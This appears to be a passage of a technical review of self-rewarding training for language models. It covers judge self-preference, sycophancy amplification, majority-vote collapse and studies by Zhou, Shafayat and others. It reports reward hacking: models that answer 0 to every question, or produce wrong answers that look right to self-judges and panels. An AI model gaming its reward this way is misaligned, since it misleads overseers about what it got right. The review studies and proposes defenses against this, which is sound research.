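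A judge might also favor a familiar style without recognizing the author. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in the same style, the excess for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues avoided the problem of style by having models judge selections rather than written text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. A developer can prevent this labeling bias by leaving authorship out of the judging prompt.

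In RAFT with a self-judge, all the candidates come from the policy, so a self-preference bonus that is equal for each of them leaves the ranking unchanged. The bonus changes training only when it is uneven, or when selection uses a fixed passing score or compares the policy's answers with someone else's. The bonus would be uneven if the judge gave more credit to the most typical examples of its own style. Fein and colleagues found something similar in reward models, whose scores correlated weakly with how typical a response was of a particular model's writing. The correlation was about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 in the strongest cases, sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

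### How a small bias grows

Recall that each round of soft choice multiplies a response's probability by roughly $e^{r(y)}$ before rescaling. More generally, let the factor be $e^{\eta r(y)}$, where $\eta$ is the strength of selection and corresponds to $1/\beta$ in reinforcement learning. Let $f(y)$ be any measurable feature of a response, such as its length. Its average after the round is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f\,e^{\eta r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\eta r}]}$$

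When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta r}$ is close to $1 + \eta r$. Substituting this and dropping terms in $\eta^2$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f] - \mathbb{E}[f] \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r)$$

The average of a feature $f$ rises if responses with more of it tend to score higher, whatever the reason. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) also proves exact formulas for this change. For reweighting of any strength $\eta$, the average changes by $\mathrm{Cov}(f, e^{\eta r})/\mathbb{E}[e^{\eta r}]$, where $r$ is the score. For best-of-n, it changes by $n\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, u^{n-1})$, where $u$ is the response's rank from 0 to 1.

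Suppose the lengths of a policy's answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. Length is unrelated to quality, but the judge adds 0.002 points per word to an otherwise fair score. Two equally good answers that differ by 50 words then differ by 0.1 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the judge picks the longer one 52.5% of the time, a bias so small that detecting it reliably would take well over a thousand comparisons.

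The covariance between length and reward is $0.002 \times 50^2 = 5$, so with $\eta = 1$ the average answer grows by 5 words per round. This kind of reweighting doesn't change the spread of a normal distribution, so the growth continues at the same pace. After ten rounds, the average answer has grown by 50 words, which is one standard deviation.

Ranking can be worse, because a bias that was harmless early in training can determine which answers are selected once they no longer differ in quality. If total scores have a standard deviation of 1, best-of-4 also adds about 5 words in the first round, because most of the differences in score come from quality. But if earlier rounds have made all the answers equally good, their scores differ only because of length, and a single round of best-of-4 adds 51 words, however small the bonus per word.

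Longer answers may be better, in which case quality also contributes to the covariance, so growth in length doesn't prove bias. Answers more than doubled in length in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, and some of the extra text may have been useful.

### Sycophancy in human preference data

The same argument applies when people supply the preferences. Shapira and colleagues use it to explain sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Let $f$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the error, and let $p$ be the share of responses that agree. The covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average rewards of agreeing and correcting responses. If 20% of responses agree and score half a point higher on average than those that correct the error, one round with $\eta = 1$ raises the share to about 29%.

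Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes when the starting policy is confident, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. The effect can still become large over many rounds. With the same half-point advantage, each round multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.65, so a policy that starts by agreeing 1% of the time would agree 60% of the time after ten rounds.

The reward advantage of agreement over correction comes from annotators' preferences. Under Bradley–Terry, its sign depends on the average log-odds with which annotators prefer agreement to correction, so a majority of votes for agreement doesn't guarantee it a higher average reward. In a hypothetical example, nine out of ten agreeing responses are pleasant and beat any correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it loses 99% of the time. Agreement wins most comparisons, but the bad response lowers its average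 reward below that of correction. Weak optimization would therefore reduce sycophancy slightly, while strong selection would increase it by discarding the bad response and keeping the pleasant ones. If half of the policy's responses agree at the start, best-of-4 raises the share to 91%.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor responses that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken guess to factual questions, generated 64 responses per prompt that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on 30 to 40% of prompts. Increasing $n$ in best-of-$n$ selection made another model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

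Fein and colleagues found the same weakness using only questions that each reward model got right when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favored that answer 24% to 63% of the time.

### Following a bias from round to round

Xu and colleagues tracked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini as they repeatedly revised their own translations, with the models' weights unchanged. Each model translated sentences, listed the errors in its translations, and rewrote them, keeping a new version only if it scored that version higher than the old one. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with five points off for each major error and one for each minor error.

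A graduate student scored 50 of each model's Yoruba-to-English translations before and after ten rounds of revision. GPT-4 overrated its translations by an average of 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 at the end. Gemini's average overestimate rose from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations hadn't measurably improved, although an automatic measure suggested that they had become more fluent. One sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes, but GPT-4's translation was about four rats that had developed it. Two revisions later, GPT-4 gave itself a perfect score, while the human score was still −11.

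The weights stayed the same, so the judge itself hadn't become more biased. Keeping only the revisions it scored higher had favored those it overrated, as best-of-n does. Xu and colleagues showed this directly with LLaMA2-7B. The model overrated a single sample by 8.8 points, the highest-scored of four samples by 14.1, and the highest-scored of 32 by 20.9. They ran the selection half of a RAFT round without the training half, so the experiment shows which errors would enter the training data but not how well a model would learn them.

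Other studies trained models without a judge. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American political news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then trained each new generation on articles written by the previous one. A classifier labeled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles right-leaning before fine-tuning. The share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles and to 67.6% by the sixth generation of training on the model's own output, then leveled off.

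Nobody ranked these articles, but the program always chose the most likely next token. This favors whatever the model already tends to write, which may account for part of the drift. Random sampling errors probably aren't the whole cause, since the 2025 version of *Bias Amplification* includes simulations in which bias grows without them.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) compared repeated training on human and synthetic text. One of its tests measures the gap in how a model treats men and women when it identifies their occupations from their biographies. The gap stayed between about 11 and 13 on human text, but generally grew on synthetic text, where it ranged from about 14 to 20 across setups. It grew before the model's general knowledge declined much, so an ordinary benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem early.

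Drift doesn't always make output more extreme. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) trained small models on political tweets that earlier models had generated, and the share of neutral tweets rose. Developers can't assume the direction of drift, so they have to measure it for each model and dataset.

None of these experiments covers the whole loop, in which a model judges its own answers and then trains on the ones it prefers. Two studies of that loop measured how stable the judgments were, and both proposed making them more consistent.

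### CREAM: discounting unstable rankings

Wang, He and colleagues (2024) worried that self-rewarding makes a model choose between equally good responses and then trains it on that arbitrary choice. Their models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, judged responses poorly when prompted to do so, so *CREAM* uses the implicit DPO reward instead. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely a response has become since the start of training.

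In each round, the current model writes five responses to every prompt. A program ranks them by the current model's implicit reward, and again by the previous model's. The consistency rate $C$ is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Training then uses the top and bottom responses with the loss

$$-\,C \log \sigma(z) \;-\; (1-C)\log \sigma(-z)$$

where $z$ is the difference that DPO normally tries to make as large as possible. This loss is smallest when $\sigma(z) = C$. If the two models agree on 73% of pairs, training aims for 73% confidence in each preference rather than certainty. Although the method is meant to discount doubtful pairs, it applies the same rate to every pair in a round, including the clear-cut ones.

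The table shows average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests and GSM8K. All the trained models had two rounds.

| Training | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 80.2% | 49.4% |
| Self-rewarding, no discount | 80.7% | 40.1% |
| Discount set by hand | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| CREAM | 83.4% | 50.5% |
| External reward model, helped by answer labels | 82.1% | 59.4% |

Self-rewarding without a discount badly damaged Llama-2. CREAM prevented this, but so did a discount set by hand, so most of the benefit came from lowering confidence in general rather than from measuring consistency. Even with CREAM, Llama-2 gained only about a point overall, compared with ten points from the external reward. Measuring consistency helped more on Llama-3, where CREAM did better than the external reward after the second round, though not after the first.

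CREAM made the rankings more stable. In the last comparison, successive Llama-3 models ranked 92% of pairs the same way, compared with 46% under ordinary self-rewarding. But the rankings were at most about 70% accurate, so many of the models' shared rankings were wrong.

### Training two internal rewards to agree

A self-rewarding model contains two scorers, the prompted judge and the implicit DPO reward. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B in the usual way and found that the two disagreed on 49.5% of new pairs in the first round and 52.5% in the third.

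Two coin flips would also disagree half the time. If the scorers are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$ and make independent errors, they disagree with probability $a + b - 2ab$. This equals one half only if $a$ or $b$ is one half, so at least one scorer would be no better than chance. Both could be better than chance only if they tended to make errors on different pairs.

Zhou and colleagues add a penalty for disagreement to the training loss and run DPO only on pairs where the two scorers agree. They also average the judge's verdicts over two prompts and both orders, and subtract points for length. They report a 14% improvement in the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, after three rounds. Because they made these changes together, this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from consistency.

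### Biases that all the scorers share

Suppose each of several scorers rates a response as the sum of its true quality, a bonus for length, and random error. Averaging many scorers' ratings shrinks the random error toward zero but leaves the length bonus unchanged if all of them apply it.

Keeping only the pairs on which scorers agree can make a shared bias worse. If two judges each independently pick the longer of two equally good answers 80% of the time, they both pick the longer one in 64% of pairs and both pick the shorter one in 4%. The longer answer therefore wins in 94% of the pairs that are kept, because the filter discards most of the pairs in which at least one judge picked the shorter answer.

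CREAM is especially exposed to this because it compares a model with its own previous version, which probably has nearly the same biases. Judges from other model families are better. Chen and colleagues show that the average of a panel's verdicts is close to an unbiased verdict if the members' biases are small or vary around zero. Length bias may sometimes meet this condition, since the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested erred in both directions. But all five of those models penalized hesitant answers and sided too often with mistaken users, so a panel of them would do the same.

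Developers can correct a shared bias directly once they know about it. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that distinguished padded answers from concise ones, then removed it. This reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007 when they used the model to choose the best of 64 answers to each GSM8K problem. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same method failed for sycophancy, because it reduced agreement with users who were right as well as with users who were wrong.

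Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but applying it requires a reliable way to detect when a response endorses a false belief. They haven't tested the penalty in training.

Outside feedback can also stop training from amplifying a judge's bias. When Xu and colleagues replaced self-feedback with a scoring model that was given a human reference translation, the translations improved from round to round. The reference was close to an answer key. In mathematics, checking against a real answer key can expose mistakes that a whole panel of judges would miss.

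## Experiments that check self-judging against known answers

In the experiments below, a model is rewarded according to its own judgments of its answers, and researchers use an answer key only to measure its accuracy during training. They can then compare how often the model judges its answers correct with how often they are correct. If both rates rise, the model is improving, but if only the first rises, it is hacking its own reward.

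The key still lets lucky guesses through, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where answer keys are common.

### Rewarding the most common answer

The simplest way for a model to reward itself is to reward answers that agree with its other answers to the same question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025).

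1. Draw 16 problems.
2. Sample 32 responses to each problem from the current model.
3. Treat the most common final answer to each problem as the correct one, ignoring responses that contain no readable answer.
4. Give a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the rest, then make one reinforcement learning update.

The update weights each response by its reward minus the average reward of the other 31. Suppose 14 responses to a problem end in 48, 10 end in 52, and the other 8 end in various other numbers. Each response ending in 48 gets a weight of $1 - 13/31$, or 0.58, and each of the others gets −0.45. If the right answer is 52, the update makes the model less likely to give it.

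The researchers trained models on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past years of the AIME (an American high-school competition), and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection. They then tested the models on other competition problems. With each training set, the model's accuracy roughly doubled at its peak. With MATH and AIME, that peak matched the peak of a model trained on the true answers. With DAPO, it was 75% of the accuracy that a model trained on the true answers eventually reached.

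These results are impressive for a method that uses no answers, but they didn't last. The model trained this way on DAPO peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got worse, while the model trained on the true answers kept improving. One pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so the decline began after the model had seen about half of the problems. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a few random tokens and the number 1. For example, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage—" and then 1.

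Training on MATH led to a similar collapse, but only after more than two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH.

When a model is rewarded for agreement among its responses, it can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the reward for consistent reasoning, warned in 2025 that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every math problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report a case of this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems, using the majority answer among 16 responses as the correct one. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

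By step 846, the model was answering 0 to unrelated questions. In its reasoning on how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose. For the maximum speed of a wheel turned by a torque $\tau_0$ against friction, it correctly derived $\tau_0/k$. Both times it then gave 0 as its final answer and earned the full reward. It could evidently still solve the problems, but training no longer rewarded it for reporting the solutions.

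Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics. The other models either failed to improve or lost their gains. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on math problems even as its reward rose.

Other rewards based on a model's confidence don't avoid the problem. He et al. compared five of them, including majority voting, and tuned four training settings for each. Nearly every combination eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding a response's total probability produced very short answers, while rewarding low entropy produced repetitive text.

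They also looked at where the early gains come from. They trained a separate copy of a model on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. Two copies went from wrong to right on their own problem, and one went from right to wrong. The other 22 became more certain of the answer they already gave. In another test, they trained on six problems where the most highly rewarded response was usually wrong. The model still went from wrong to right on two problems it hadn't trained on. Training can raise accuracy just by making a model more decisive, even when it rewards wrong answers.

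### Why unrelated problems end up with the same answer

In theory, majority voting makes the model settle on each problem's own most common answer. This explains why wrong answers persist, but not why a question about sugar and a question about a wheel would both get the answer 0, or why the number of problems matters. He et al. found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more.

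Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on the parameters that problems share. Suppose each problem has two possible answers, and the log-odds of the first answer to problem $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ affects all of them. In a real model, $v$ might be a general preference for a particular number. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly $v$ influences each problem.

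With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, but $v$ receives some from every problem. If $N$ is small, the answer to each problem settles quickly and separately, and is then hard to shift through $v$. If $N$ is large, the answers take longer to settle, so a chance drift in $v$ has time to grow until it moves them all to the same side.

For votes among three responses, let $p$ be the probability of a problem's favored answer. The favored answer gains ground at a speed proportional to $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which peaks at 0.096 when $p$ is 0.79. In simulations, collapse set in at about

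$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(0.096/F_0)}$$

problems, where $F_0$ is the speed at the start of training. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and favored answers that start at 62%, this gives about 500 problems. If they start at 73%, it gives about 4,500. If they start above 79%, a small drift fades away and the model never collapses, however many problems there are.

Ding tested the idea on a small Transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory was less accurate about when this network would collapse, and no one has measured $\lambda$ in a large language model. But the theory fits the observation that models collapse sooner on difficult problems, where they start out less certain.

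### Attempts to prevent the collapse

The most reliable safeguard is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems, and used the true answers to find when accuracy peaked. Accuracy on all their other test sets peaked at almost the same time, so a small sample was enough. This method still needs known answers, but far fewer than ordinary training requires.

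They also tried fixing the labels by having the starting model vote once on each problem before training and using its answers as the key throughout. Wrong labels stay wrong, but the policy can't change them, so it can no longer raise its reward by giving the same answer to everything. Training was much more stable than with labels that changed at every step and reached about the same accuracy, so updating the labels apparently added little useful information.

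A third approach was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. The researchers chose these problems either by the model's true success rate or by how often its answers agreed with each other, which requires no answer key. Both versions ran for three passes without collapsing and came close to the accuracy of training on all of DAPO with the true answers. The average reward soon reached about 0.9, so the model had little to gain from further agreement. Shafayat and colleagues note that the model could still collapse with longer training.

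*Co-rewarding* (2025) is a compromise between fixed and changing labels. A second copy of the model, the teacher, votes on the answers. After each step, its parameters move a small fraction of the way toward the policy's, and this fraction shrinks during training. If the fraction is 1%, the teacher takes about 70 steps to reflect half of a sudden change in the policy. This reduces the reward from a quick exploit, but if the policy stays in a bad state for long enough, the teacher will end up in that state too. Another version of the method rewards the model for giving the same answer to a question and to a rephrased copy of it. This should catch answers that depend on the wording, but not a model that answers 0 to both.

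Penalizing agreement directly has had modest results. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30 AIME problems. Agreement among its responses rose much faster when it was trained on majority votes than on the true answers, while accuracy leveled off at around step 125. Their method gives less weight to problems on which nearly all the responses agree and uses the model's confidence to improve the vote. Together these raised the average on three benchmarks from 51.6% to between 53% and 54%. Ding tried a bonus for varied answers across a batch, which stopped the small Transformer from giving one answer to everything, but the model then collapsed in a different way and still lost accuracy.

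Preparing the model before this training begins may help more. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 43,500 math problems with detailed reasoning that ended in the right answer, and the model then improved under majority voting. It didn't improve when they fine-tuned it on the same problems with only the final solutions. Another 52 billion tokens of mathematical pretraining increased the gain. These steps use a lot of outside information, so they make self-rewarding safer partly by leaving the model less to work out for itself.

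### Rewarding answers that the judge accepts

A prompted judge receives each problem with the response, so it should detect a model that answers 0 to everything. Zhou tested whether training could produce other kinds of wrong answers that the judge would accept.

Qwen3-4B was both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, the policy generated four answers to each of 128 GSM8K training problems. The judge received the problem, the final answer and the steps leading to it, and returned a score from 0 to 1. An answer passed if it scored at least 0.5. DPO then trained the policy to prefer passing answers to failing ones. Zhou turned off the model's long reasoning and asked for a brief answer in a fixed format to keep accuracy low, so that there would be plenty of wrong answers for the judge to catch.

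On 1,319 test problems, averaged over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94. Accuracy against the answer key barely changed, going from 0.209 to 0.202, so about four in five answers were still wrong. In separate runs of five rounds, the share accepted stayed near 0.9 and accuracy didn't measurably change.

A simple formula shows where the gap comes from. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, FPR the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects. The pass rate is $a(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}$, and subtracting $a$ gives

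$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR} - a\,\mathrm{FNR}$$

In one of the three runs, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers before training and rejected 3.6% of right ones, so the gap was $0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036$, or 0.51. After training, it accepted 90.6% of wrong answers and rejected 3.5% of right ones, which gives $0.798 \times 0.906 - 0.202 \times 0.035$, or 0.72. (The average over all three runs was 0.735.) More than two thirds of the final gap existed before training, because the judge already accepted most wrong answers. Training then removed most of its limited ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

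The formula also implies that the gap can't exceed $1-a$. This bound holds automatically because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. It still shows that a policy with few wrong answers leaves little room for this kind of hacking.

To check whether the judge's reward was responsible, Zhou repeated the training with a reward for matching the answer key. The gap then changed by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by about three points, so DPO itself wasn't the cause.

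The policy's answers had changed as well as the judge. Zhou used a frozen copy of the judge from before training, which accepted 65% of the policy's old wrong answers and 89% of its new wrong answers. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average than before, so a preference for long answers can't explain the increase. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

### Other judges accept the same mistakes

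If the policy had only found a quirk of its own judge, another model should detect the errors. Zhou had four other judges score the same answers, then formed a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma that accepted an answer only if all three models accepted it. The table shows results from one run.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the self-judge) | 65% | 91% |
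| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of three | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after the training, though only Qwen3-4B had taken part in it. The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers and only 64% of the right ones, so its approval was very weak evidence that an answer was right. Across all three runs, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers on average.

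The panel failed mostly because each judge accepted too many wrong answers, and only partly because their errors overlapped. If the errors had been independent, all three judges would have accepted a wrong answer $0.906 \times 0.568 \times 0.918$, or 47%, of the time. The actual rate was 55%. A panel of judges that each accepted 10% of wrong answers would be far stricter, even if their errors overlapped somewhat.

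When the panel was used as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. The policy had learned to make mistakes that look right to judges in general, and its accuracy still hadn't changed.

### A judge that solves the problem first

Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the answer and reject the policy's answer if uncertain. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only a match. The share fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Llama-3.1-8B also improved, accepting 3.5%.

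Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished worked equally well. On the full test set, Qwen3-4B then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

This works because a judge whose answer isn't influenced by the policy's can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate can't be higher than its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge, so if it had judged independently, it would have accepted at most about 7% of wrong answers. With the recompute instruction it accepted 71.9%, about ten times that limit, which suggests that it either copied the policy's answer or never did the calculation.

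Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge committing to an answer first, but the judges also seem to have differed in how much they reasoned. The ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens, in a format that put the score before the explanation. The other judge solved 93% of the problems, while the same model solved only 21% as a policy writing brief answers, so it must have reasoned much more as a judge. A fairer comparison would let the ordinary judge reason for as long before scoring. Both explanations support having the judge solve the problem itself.

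Independence also becomes harder to maintain as the policy improves. Suppose a judge fails 7% of all problems, and the policy fails those too. If the policy fails 80% of all problems, the judge can solve more than 90% of the problems the policy gets wrong. Once the policy fails only 10%, the judge fails 70% of the problems the policy gets wrong. It will accept the policy's wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake, which is especially likely when the two are copies of the same model.

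The judge must also be able to solve the problem. On a programming task, committing to a solution first made an 8-billion-parameter judge less gullible, reducing its gap from 0.38 to 0.23. But the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for essays or most advice.

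When Zhou trained the policy with rewards from the judge that solves each problem without seeing the policy's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the hacking, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same. Such a judge in effect writes an answer key, much like the fixed labels of Shafayat and colleagues, so the policy can learn from it only what it could learn from a key with the same mistakes.

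### How far the result extends

The most serious objection is that Zhou prevented the policy from reasoning. Models normally reason when answering math problems, and the gap nearly disappears when they reason at length. The table compares four settings after training.

| Task and model | Accuracy before training | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B, brief answers | 21% | 0.74 | 91% |
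| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B, brief answers | 32% | 0.62 | 93% |
| Altered GSM8K problems, Qwen3-4B, chain of thought | 84% | 0.09 | 54% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B | 89% | −0.04 | – |

TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The gap on it was slightly negative, meaning the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones.

In the single chain-of-thought run, the judge was still unreliable, accepting 54% of wrong answers. The gap was small because only about 16% of the policy's answers were wrong, so the wrong answers that the judge accepted made up about 9% of all answers ($0.16 \times 0.54 \approx 0.09$). The same judge could do much more harm on a task that the policy usually fails.

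A programming experiment provides some evidence for this, because the model could reason at length. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and selected the one it judged best. As the number of candidates grew from 1 to 16, the gap between the model's verdicts and the results of hidden tests grew from 0.20 to 0.59. The selected programs passed the tests 27% of the time with one candidate and 29% with 16. Selection, which is half of a RAFT round, therefore raised the model's ratings of the programs far more than their pass rate. But Zhou didn't train a policy on this task, so it isn't clear how much wider training would have made the gap.

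The outcome also varies between runs and models. When Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge on GSM8K, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. The remedy worked in all three runs where Zhou tried it, but one of these used a seed that hadn't led to hacking with the ordinary judge either. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start.

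All of these models have at most 14 billion parameters, and much stronger ones now solve nearly every GSM8K problem, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to current systems. But the decomposition applies to a judge of any size, and even the strongest models are usually wrong on some tasks. No one has repeated the full experiment with a frontier model on such a task.

### Why RLSR succeeded

In RLSR, Simonds and colleagues also trained a small model on its own verdicts, and its true accuracy rose. They froze the judge, but that alone can't explain the gain, because Zhou's frozen judge also accepted far more wrong answers after training, and three of the four RLSR judging prompts failed with a frozen judge.

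How easy an answer is to check probably matters most. RLSR's judge could check a Countdown answer by evaluating the expression, or an integral by differentiating it. The final answer to a GSM8K problem is just a number, so a judge has to solve the problem to check it. RLSR's judge was also given only the final answer, so the policy couldn't sway it with a plausible explanation, while Zhou's judge was given the steps as well.

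As a result, RLSR's judge started out far more accurate. On simple integrals, where both of its error rates were about 10% and the policy started at 54% accuracy, the decomposition gives a gap of $0.46 \times 0.10 - 0.54 \times 0.10$, or about −0.01. The gap is near zero because the two kinds of error nearly canceled out, although one verdict in ten was wrong. A right answer was 80 percentage points more likely to pass than a wrong one, compared with 31 points for Zhou's judge before training.

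The policies also differed in how much they could improve. RLSR's policy could reason at length, and its responses grew longer as it learned to search for solutions, which left room for its gain of about 20% on Countdown. Zhou's policy had to answer briefly, and even a perfect reward raised its accuracy by only three points. When a policy can hardly become more correct, it can earn more reward mainly by getting more wrong answers accepted. Zhou's setup therefore shows how bad self-judging can get when the policy has little room to improve.

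RLSR's success may also have been temporary. The false-positive rate on the simple integrals rose gradually during training, even as accuracy improved. Simonds and colleagues suspected that some of the answers marked wrong were correct but in a format their checker couldn't parse, so the true rate may have been lower.

Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time. An informative experiment would be to train a policy on GSM8K with full reasoning allowed and a judge that sees only the final answer, then repeat the training on hard problems that the policy usually fails to solve. If the gap stayed small on the hard problems, the restricted answers would explain Zhou's result better than the judge would. If the gap grew, the ease of checking would better explain RLSR's success.

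## How AI developers use these methods

Most developers who publish their recipes filter a model's samples with an answer key, a program or a reward model trained on human preferences. They rarely let the model select its own training data unaided. They also tend to combine reinforcement learning with rejection sampling, which may come before it, after it, or between two of its stages.

### Llama 2: rejection sampling, then PPO

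In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, Meta's open-weight chat model, on human preferences. They used only rejection sampling for the first four, then ran PPO starting from the model that rejection sampling had produced.

In each round, the latest 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the team fine-tuned it on the answer that the reward model scored highest. The smaller Llama 2 models trained on the large model's answers instead of their own. Between rounds, annotators compared responses from the newest model, and the team used these comparisons to update the reward models. The reward therefore changed during training, whereas the theory of overoptimization assumes that it stays fixed.

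The team also found that the model could forget skills during training. They trained the third version only on samples from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poetry, although it improved overall. After that, the researchers selected the best samples from all earlier versions as well as the latest one. They reported that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but gave no figures.

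### DeepSeek-R1: filtered samples for a fresh model

To build DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from 2025, DeepSeek-AI used reinforcement learning before it sampled and filtered responses. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model on a few thousand worked examples and then with GRPO, mostly on problems with checkable answers. The developers then sampled several responses per prompt from this model and kept the correct ones. Where a program couldn't check an answer, another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared it with a reference answer. The developers also filtered out reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read.

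About 600,000 reasoning examples remained. The developers added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, and used the whole set to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model, which had been through no reinforcement learning. Restarting from this model is practical because developers can delete garbled reasoning from a file of examples far more easily than they can stop a trained model from producing it. They then ran a second stage of reinforcement learning.

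Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 74.0% before the restart and 78.1% after it, and the score on a code-editing benchmark rose from 25.6% to 44.8%. The new data also covered writing and software engineering, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the filtered reasoning. In a better test, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples gave 72.6% on the AIME, while large-scale reinforcement learning on the same base model gave 47.0%. The examples came from a much stronger model, so this shows the value of a good teacher more than that of training a model on its own samples.

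### Preparing agents for reinforcement learning

An agent takes many steps, such as clicks or searches, and usually receives a reward only at the end. If it can't yet produce valid actions, it will have few successes to learn from during reinforcement learning. Several teams therefore first fine-tune the agent on its own successful or well-formed attempts.

In *T²PO*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on WebShop, a simulated online store with over a million products. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on its own samples after filtering out malformed and low-quality actions. The final agent completed 81.6% of its shopping tasks, compared with 61.3% without this step. Removing either of the method's other two main components reduced the success rate by less. Much of the benefit may have come from learning the required format, which the model might also have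 learned through longer reinforcement learning.

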